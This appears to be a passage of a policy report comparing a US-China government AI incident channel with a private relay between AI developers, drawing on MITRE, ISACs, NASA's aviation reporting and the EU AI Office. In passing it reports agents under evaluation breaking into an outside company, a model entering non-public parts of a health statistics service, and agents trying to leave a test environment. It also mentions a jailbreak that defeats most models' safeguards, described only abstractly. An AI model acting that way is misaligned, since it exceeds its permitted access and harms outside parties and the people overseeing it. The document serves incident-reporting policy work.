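Subgroups under a coordinating group would include people from industry as well as technical officials. OpenAI and Moonshot could then help define an incident, and perhaps persuade officials to let companies exchange certain warnings directly. But the companies could hardly use the subgroups to warn each other about an unrepaired flaw, because an engineer who described it there would be disclosing it to both governments.

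### Hotlines that nobody answered

Karson and Koh argue for a new emergency line between Washington and Beijing by pointing to the record of the existing ones. Calls on the Beijing–Washington hotline went unanswered after the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after the collision of American and Chinese military aircraft near Hainan Island in 2001. China left a second line, the Defense Telephone Link, unused during Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022 and the dispute over a Chinese balloon in 2023.

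The defence line is also slow, because a call requires 48 hours' notice. If the agents that broke into Hugging Face had attacked a Chinese company instead, officials using that line could not have spoken until more than a day after the damage.

Karson and Koh chose these four failures to make a point, and they do not say how many calls went through. In each case the two governments were already in a dispute, and silence was probably a way of showing anger. An AI accident might be easier to talk about because neither government wanted it. However, the side harmed will not know at first that it was an accident, and may be angry enough to ignore the phone while the other side is trying to explain.

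A channel attached to trade talks has a similar weakness because a quarrel over tariffs could interrupt it. AsiaOne reports that the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips three days before the Shenzhen summit. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) cites analysts who expect those restrictions to test the truce between the two countries. Keeping chips off the agenda in September was therefore sensible. But ThePrint reported that the Americans also wanted to use the talks to raise the alleged distillation of American models, which would put the companies' most bitter dispute in the same meetings as the safety channel.

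### How the two would compare

Any comparison is between an announced channel with no published rules and a relay that does not exist. Their likely strengths still differ quite clearly:

| | Government channel | Company relay |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Fast between officials, if somebody is always on duty. But the developer must first tell its government, and the other government must then find the companies that need to know | Fast to reach engineers, though triage takes time and a second intermediary in China would take more |
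| Technical detail | Enough to explain what happened and how serious it is | Enough to test and repair a model, within the limits of export law |
| Willingness to report | Low if a report could start an investigation | Higher if members receive useful warnings in return |
| Exposure to political disputes | High | Lower, but either government could order its companies to leave |
| Authority to act | Can order a company to stop, warn hospitals and power companies, and reassure the other side's military | Can only ask |

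A government can pass on only what it knows, so the channel's speed depends on how quickly companies report incidents to their own government. That step is the weakest one in the United States. Karson and Koh concede that both countries' domestic systems for reporting AI incidents are underdeveloped. Chinese rules require companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours, but California's law did not cover the July break-in. Beijing might therefore learn of a Chinese laboratory's accident sooner than Washington would learn of an American one.

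Politics would also affect a company relay. Brookings and Tsinghua University have led unofficial talks on AI and national security for seven years. In Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), Edelman says that such talks rest on mutual interest because the governments do not trust each other, and that the political relationship weighs even on academic exchanges. Companies with export licences to protect would probably be more nervous than academics.

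### Should governments control the warnings?

There is a good case for leaving warnings to governments when one country could mistake an accident for an attack. OpenAI disclosed that in June 2026 one of its models got into non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. It happened during an internal training and evaluation exercise, and OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes.

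Suppose the model had entered a Chinese ministry's network instead. Chinese investigators would have found an intruder using an American company's computers, and an apology from OpenAI would not have shown that the US government was uninvolved. A prompt message from Washington might not have convinced them either, but it would have carried more weight. American officials could also have promised that the company would stop the exercise and preserve the evidence. Christopher LaRoche warns in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, as summarised by EconoTimes, that the two countries lack shared criteria for when an incident deserves notice. Without them, one side could still misread a technical event as an attack.

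Governments also have a legitimate interest in what companies tell a rival country. An American developer that sends message A to China puts both its own and its competitors' models at risk, and it is in no position to judge that risk for the whole country. It might also have commercial reasons to play down a serious accident.

However, if every warning had to pass through government officials, intelligence agencies that wanted to exploit a flaw could argue for delaying or blocking the warning about it. Officials might also hold back a warning as a bargaining chip in the trade talks, and neither the companies nor the public would find out.

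### Would companies tell each other more?

When a company tells the government about a serious mistake, the government can punish it. In September, Bessent told AI companies that the government "cannot absolve you of responsibility" (headline of Pringle 2026, in *If AI is going to destroy humanity*). He was right to refuse them that protection, but a lawyer who heard him would be slower to approve a voluntary report to the Treasury. California's lawsuit against OpenAI, which cites the company's own statements, is another reason for caution.

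Unlike a government, another developer can't fine a company that reports an incident. It may have the same problem, and it can offer something in return, such as a working fix. Members of the Frontier Model Forum already exchange jailbreaks on this basis.

There is little evidence that companies are more open with their peers than with governments. OpenAI told California officials that it had lost control of its agents, but nobody outside the Forum knows what it told the other members. Competitors can also use a company's bad news to win customers or recruit staff. If the warning goes to a Chinese company, a Chinese ministry or an American court may obtain it.

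Companies would probably be franker with each other about small failures and near misses than about disasters. If a company's AI agents try to leave a test environment and its controls stop them, the company has little reason to call the government, but it might want to ask whether other companies have seen the same thing. Once somebody is hurt, the company will have to deal with the authorities anyway.

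### Where messages A and B would go

Message A should go through a company relay. It describes a hazard, so it would fall outside Karson and Koh's definition of an incident and probably outside the "serious incidents" in Bessent's speech. The people who can fix the flaw work for the developers. Sending the full phrasing through the government channel would give the other state a working attack and add days before any engineer saw it.

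The government channel would be the better choice if criminals were already using the flaw to do serious harm. If a jailbroken model had helped someone prepare a biological attack, for example, police and health officials in both countries would need to know at once. They would need to know what the person had learned and who else might have learned it, but they could do without the jailbreak's phrasing.

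Message B could be split between the two. Governments should tell each other that an attack happened if it crossed a border, hit critical infrastructure or looked like the work of a state. Their message could be very short, giving only which systems the agents entered and when, whether the agents were still active, and whom to call. Kyle Chan, a Brookings fellow whom EconoTimes also cites, thinks cooperation might begin with limited technical exchanges of this kind, which reveal nothing sensitive.

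The relay would carry the lessons for other laboratories, such as the danger of unsolvable tasks and very long runs. Officials have little use for these lessons, which are probably too minor to justify an emergency alert. Many attacks might stay inside one country and cause modest damage. The government channel would not report such an attack, so the relay would be the only private way for developers in the other country to hear about it.

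## How could a relay be assembled from existing parts?

Most parts of a relay already exist. MITRE, an American non-profit, accepts confidential reports of AI incidents. For 50 years, NASA has protected the identity of people who report aviation mistakes. The European Union's AI Office can receive incident reports from both American and Chinese developers. A relay could copy much of what they do, but NASA's anonymity would be hard to reproduce. There are only a few frontier AI developers in the world, so the source of a report would be easier to guess than it is among the hundreds of thousands of pilots in the United States.

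### MITRE's private reports

MITRE runs research centres for the US government and maintains CVE, the main public list of software vulnerabilities. In October 2024 it launched AI Incident Sharing, which it developed with more than 15 companies (MITRE, 2024). Anyone can privately report an attack or accident involving AI through the scheme's public website. MITRE then considers the sender's organisation for a trusted group that receives anonymised reports of other incidents. The AI Incident Database does not take private reports or reward contributors in this way.

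MITRE based its reports on STIX, a standard format that lets different companies' security software exchange information about threats (Colter, Bendelac and colleagues, *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI*, 2024). If a relay used the same format, a recipient's software could start looking for a stolen password or a hostile server as soon as a warning arrived. STIX would be less useful for explaining why a model misbehaved, because its designers had human attackers in mind.

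The scheme covers real incidents in "operational" AI systems, so it might exclude message A, the warning about a flaw that defeats most leading models' safeguards, if testers found the flaw before anyone exploited it. Message B, the warning that agents under evaluation have attacked an outside company, is a borderline case because the attack was real but the agents were in testing.

Microsoft was the only Frontier Model Forum member among MITRE's named partners, and none was a Chinese AI developer. MITRE also does much of its work for the US government, which a Chinese company would notice. It is hard to tell how many confidential reports the scheme attracts. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026), an update on the wider project, lists more than 20 new public case studies and a first "Rapid Response Report" on emerging incidents, but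 gives no figure for private submissions.

### The centre Washington has been planning

An information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC) is a hub where companies in a sector such as finance or health care warn each other about threats. In July 2025, the White House called for an AI version that would share AI security information across American critical infrastructure. Cybersecurity Dive reported that it would be the first ISAC for a technology instead of a sector.

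Progress on a US centre for sharing AI information has been slow. In February 2026 an official at CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, described the plan as a "pre-decisional memo" with no launch date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). The government wanted to avoid duplicating what companies already did. IT-ISAC, an existing centre, had made a similar point in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*. By November CISA was missing from public discussions of the White House's new AI task force, according to Geller's *As the White House touts its AI task force, CISA is conspicuously missing* (2026).

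A June executive order in the Federal Register (2026) directed the Treasury to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and infrastructure operators to find software vulnerabilities and coordinate repairs. The White House launched it on 14 July as Gold Eagle. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reports that the administration had not specified which agency would run it day to day or how it would protect sensitive data. Whoever sets up a relay would have to settle the same two questions before any company sent it a warning.

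In *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, Geller (2026) reports that experts thought the government's promises for Gold Eagle were overblown but that it could help organisations decide what to patch first. Gold Eagle would be a sensible place to report the software flaws that OpenAI's agents exploited in July. But its remit does not cover lessons about test design, and a jailbreak may not count as a software vulnerability.

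American companies have also lost some legal protection for such conversations. According to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*, the government's new forum for infrastructure companies lacks its predecessor's liability protections. Health-ISAC's security chief said that companies had relied on those protections to speak candidly. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) had already warned that voluntary sharing between AI laboratories and the government faced obstacles and would probably be insufficient as transparency became more costly.

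The planned AI centre could still help a relay's American office by passing relevant warnings on to hospitals and power companies. It would do nothing for developers in China, and setting up the relay could not wait until the centre opens.

### How NASA gets people to admit mistakes

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood an approach and descended too early. A United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same accident six weeks before. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

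The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme the following year. Pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which knew a lot about aviation and had no power to punish anyone, began running the Aviation Safety Reporting System in the FAA's place.

A pilot who files a report writes their name and contact details on a separate strip of the form. NASA's analysts, many of them former pilots and air traffic controllers, may call the pilot with questions. They then remove identifying details from the report and return the strip to the pilot without keeping a copy. They publish many of the reports in a searchable database and send alerts about urgent hazards to whoever can fix them.

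The returned strip is the pilot's proof that they filed a report. The FAA waives fines and suspensions for pilots who broke a rule unintentionally, provided they reported it within ten days and had no violation in the previous five years. The FAA still records the violation, and private parties can still sue the pilot. The waiver doesn't cover crimes or accidents, and NASA passes reports of those to the authorities with the pilot's name attached.

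Similar rules would work well for message A, since the flaw has not harmed anyone. Message B might lose its protection because the agents harmed an outside company, which might require a criminal investigation. Earlier near misses, such as the outage in OpenAI's network on 4 July, would probably still be protected. A relay that followed NASA's example would therefore do most to encourage reports of small failures.

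A relay could not grant immunity itself. American and Chinese regulators would each have to promise not to use a domestic company's warning to punish it. Croxton and colleagues want the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to host their proposed federal hub because, like NASA, it does not enforce rules.

### Reports to the EU's AI Office

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, has legal authority over both American and Chinese developers. The EU's AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever it is based. If the model poses "systemic risk", its provider must report serious incidents to the office without undue delay. The Act presumes such a risk if training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations, and the Commission can also designate models below that threshold. The reporting duty still applies if the model's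 weights are openly released.

These duties began to apply in August 2025. Under the Act, the Commission could enforce them from August 2026, with fines of up to 3 per cent of a provider's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A voluntary code of practice adds deadlines for the first report, including two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. The code's first signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but no Chinese developer. A Chinese company that sells a powerful enough model in Europe must still obey the Act.

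Article 78 requires officials to protect trade secrets and other confidential information. It lets the Commission exchange such information with foreign regulators that have agreed to keep it confidential. But the Act creates no channel for passing one developer's report to its competitors. Message A would usually fall outside the reporting duty anyway, because the flaw has not yet caused serious harm.

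A company's lawyers would be wary of reporting to the AI Office, much as pilots were wary of reporting to the FAA, because the office that receives the report can also fine the company. The office could still help a relay in a small way by adding a box to its incident form that companies could tick to send a short, anonymous version to other developers. The company would already have gathered the facts, so this would take little extra work.

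### Following one warning through a relay

Suppose an American developer's agents break into an outside company during a cybersecurity test. The developer has stopped the agents and told the victim, and now wants to warn other developers, including some in China. The relay has an American office and a Chinese office. Each office exchanges warnings with the other and with the companies in its own country.

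The developer starts with a short form. Karson and Koh suggest the two governments could build a template for their own channel from the OECD's criteria, the AI Incident Database and the harm framework from CSET, a Georgetown research centre. A relay could use the same sources. CSET recommends a standard set of information, with some allowance for the needs of different fields. Croxton and colleagues say a form should require as little information as possible but let senders give as much as they like.

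| Field | Based on | What the developer might write |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | OECD criteria | Incident |
| Harm | CSET's framework | Tangible: agents entered an outside company's servers |
| Type of system | AI Incident Database's general labels | Agents built on a large language model |
| Task and autonomy | OECD criteria | Cybersecurity test, with no human approval between steps |
| Cause | AI Incident Database's "known" and "potential" marks | Potential: some tasks were unsolvable, and the agents had days to keep trying |
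| What to check | New | Traffic leaving test machines, tasks that no model has solved, messages between agents |
| Current status | New | The developer has stopped the agents |
| Permitted recipients | New | Developers in both countries |

The form leaves out server logs, the model's name and the steps needed to repeat the attack. Recipients who need more can ask for it.

**Removing identifying details.** A staff member in the American office calls the developer to check the facts. The office then replaces the developer's name with a case number and removes the date, the victim's identity and the name of the test. Staff also rewrite the text in plain language, because an engineer may have inadvertently used a company's internal name for a tool.

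**Triage.** Staff decide whether the warning is credible, who needs it and how quickly. They can mark it "unconfirmed" and send it before anyone knows the full cause. They also check earlier cases to see whether another company has reported the same problem. For message A, they would need to test the flaw on several models, which requires different skills and much tighter security.

**Release.** Recipients agree not to try to identify the sender and to use the warning only to test and repair their own systems, a narrower version of the Frontier Model Forum's covered uses. Staff decide how much each recipient should see, and could start from a 2025 proposal.

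In Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share with an International Network of AISIs?*, the question is what government AI safety institutes should tell each other. Thurnherr looks at whether the information is proprietary or sensitive, and whether a leak would advance AI capabilities or threaten national security. There are three tiers:

- **"No Brainers"** are safe to share by default. They include incident definitions and standards for evaluating models or managing risk.
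- **The "Gray Area"** needs a decision in each case. It includes preliminary safety research, detailed evaluation methods and test results for models already in use.
- **"High Trust" information** should stay out of the wider network for now. It includes model weights, test results for unreleased models and detailed reports of cyber incidents at AI companies.

In Thurnherr's categories, the relay's blank form and definitions would be No Brainers. The full account of the break-in would be High Trust, though Thurnherr allows that institutes could share less detailed incident reports. A few sentences about unsolvable tasks would probably fall in the Gray Area, as would a note that a certain type of safeguard fails. The phrasing behind message A would be High Trust until the affected developers had fixed their models. Thurnherr was writing about a network that does not include China, so a relay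 between rivals should be at least as strict.

**Acknowledgement.** Each recipient confirms receipt of the warning and later tells the relay whether it found the same problem. The relay passes these answers back so the sender learns whether the warning was useful. Recipients can ask questions by quoting the case number. When the case is closed, the office deletes the record that links the number to the sender, as NASA does by returning the strip. The office would have to delete these records on a fixed schedule and stop if a lawsuit seemed likely, because destroying evidence can be illegal.

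**Referral to governments.** The relay reminds the developer which authorities it may have to notify but does not report on its behalf, except when life or critical infrastructure is in immediate danger. It tells members about this exception before they join. CISA (2025) published a playbook on how companies can share AI incidents and what the agency will do with the information. Both offices of a relay would need something similar, and the Chinese office would also need to explain which reports it must file with ministries.

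### How easily could recipients guess the sender?

Removing a name does little good if only a few companies could have sent the warning. The numbers in this example are illustrative.

Six American companies could have sent the warning about the break-in, and a Chinese recipient considers them equally likely. If the text contains no clues, the recipient has a one-in-six chance of guessing the sender. But if the warning describes a type of test that only two of the six run, the chance rises to one in two, even though the relay has removed the sender's name. In general, if the details fit *k* equally likely companies, the chance is 1/*k*.

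Some recipients will know more than that. If the other company that runs the test also gets the warning, it knows it didn't send it, so it can identify the sender. The two companies may also not be equally likely to have sent the warning. If one runs the test three times as often as the other, and each run carries the same risk, other recipients should put the chance that the more frequent tester sent it at three in four.

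The relay has a few ways to make guessing harder, and all of them make the warning less useful:

| What the relay does | Companies that fit | Chance of a correct guess | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removes only the name | 2 | 1 in 2 | Recipients lose almost nothing |
| Describes "a long test of agents" instead of the specific test | 4 | 1 in 4 | Recipients have to review many more tests, and some won't bother |
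| Waits four weeks, by which time a third company is running the same test | 3 | 1 in 3 | Another developer may have the same accident first |
| Pools American and Chinese warnings without giving the country, when two Chinese companies also fit | 4 | 1 in 4 | Recipients cannot judge which country's rules apply |

Delaying a warning can be dangerous. Suppose that ten other developers each have a 1 per cent chance per week of suffering the same accident, and that a warning would prevent it. Over a four-week delay, the chance that at least one of them has the accident is 1 − 0.99<sup>40</sup>, or about 33 per cent. The same delay lowers the sender's chance of being identified only from one in two to one in three.

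Pooling can also reveal which companies reported a problem. If only two American companies run the test, both report the same problem, and the relay announces that two American companies have had it, everyone can work out who they are. Pooling hides the companies' identities only when more companies fit the description than have reported.

The relay could tell senders roughly how many companies match the description in a draft report and let them choose the wording. If investigators later traced the attack anyway, the sender would need legal protection more than anonymity.

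### Three places to start

Experts in AI security think this kind of work is worthwhile, at least within one country. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 specialists, 14 of whom took part in a workshop that scored possible projects. Information and incident sharing ranked second for importance and sixth for cost-effectiveness, where cost included effort and difficulty of coordination as well as money. Frameworks and playbooks for responding to incidents ranked third for cost-effectiveness but outside the top ten for importance.

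The ranking offers limited support for a relay to China. The experts thought the most important project was a strategy to deter foreign states from stealing or sabotaging AI, and several of them would probably name China first among those states. The group was also small, and some of the paper's authors work for companies that sell AI security services. Still, the scores are a reason to start with the simpler pieces, such as shared playbooks, before paying for a large institution.

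#### Delayed public lessons

The cheapest option is a public bulletin. Developers would send short accounts of failures to an editor, who would remove identifying details, wait until any flaw had been fixed, and publish the lessons in English and Chinese. NASA has published a similar newsletter for decades, and MITRE now updates its public catalogue of attacks on AI every month.

Two or three editors and some legal advice would probably cost less than $1 million a year. Because anyone could read the bulletin, sending it to China would raise few export-control questions, though the editors would still have to handle unpublished drafts carefully.

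Lawyers would likely remove anything interesting from the bulletin, leaving developers with little that they had not already read in the news. Even a good bulletin would arrive too late for a developer about to run the same test, and it could not carry message A until the flaw was harmless. The bulletin would still give engineers in both countries some practice at describing failures in the same terms.

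#### A pilot with one Chinese body

The Frontier Model Forum could try exchanging private warnings with a single organisation in China, such as Shanghai AI Laboratory or the China AI Safety and Development Association. The Forum's *Progress Update* from February allows for a pilot with other companies and for new channels with governments and other "relevant stakeholders". A Chinese research body would fit more easily into one of those channels, because it would not have to join the members' agreement.

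The pilot could last six months and carry only lessons like those in message B. It should start with each side sending the other several test warnings about imaginary incidents. Staff would record how long recipients took to acknowledge the warnings, whether engineers understood the translation, and who else had seen them. The tests could reveal that an address was out of date or that a Chinese ministry wanted a copy, without risking real secrets.

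Most of the money would go to lawyers and a few staff on each side. Even $1 million would be a third of the Forum's 2025 income, so its members or a foundation would probably have to provide extra money. The Chinese body would need its own funding.

The pilot could easily end without either side sending a real warning. Both sides might be reluctant to go first, especially if Washington had just accused another Chinese developer of distillation. The organisers could reduce this risk by asking each side to send at least one genuine lesson, however minor. If neither did so within six months, there would be little point in building anything bigger.

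#### A standing relay

A permanent organisation could eventually handle messages A and B at any hour. It would need secure computers, model testers, translators and lawyers in both countries.

Keeping one person on duty at all times takes about five employees, because a week has 168 hours and people take holidays. Two offices would need ten people just to answer urgent messages. Washington and Beijing are 12 or 13 hours apart, so each office could cover the other's nights. But then Chinese staff would sometimes be the first to read an American company's original report, and American staff the first to read a Chinese company's, which many companies would refuse to accept. Each office could avoid this by hiring its own night staff, but that would cost more.

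Croxton and colleagues estimate that their American hub would cost $10 million to $25 million a year, which gives a rough idea of what a relay would cost. They based the lower figure on the initial funding for NIST's AI Safety Institute. For the upper figure, they looked at a mandatory cyber reporting programme that received $73.9 million in 2024. A relay would receive far fewer reports than either, but it would have to work in two languages and under two legal systems.

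Gekker and colleagues suggest funding such bodies through membership fees and requiring members to contribute warnings if they want to receive them. Fees would be awkward here because an American company might need legal advice before helping to fund an office that serves Zhipu, and a Chinese company might face questions about funding an American one. Separate national funding for the two offices would be simpler, but it would make each office more dependent on its own government.

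Singapore or Switzerland might look like a more neutral host for shared staff than the United States or China, but American export rules would still apply to American technology there. Spies would have a strong reason to target the relay because its files would describe unfixed flaws, so it should hold as few details as possible and delete them quickly.

The most likely failure is that companies would send too few warnings to justify the cost. Good engineers would leave a job in which nothing happened, and their replacements might not be ready when an urgent warning came. One leak could also make every member stop sending warnings. A standing relay would therefore make sense only after a pilot had carried genuine warnings and at least one recipient had fixed something because of them.
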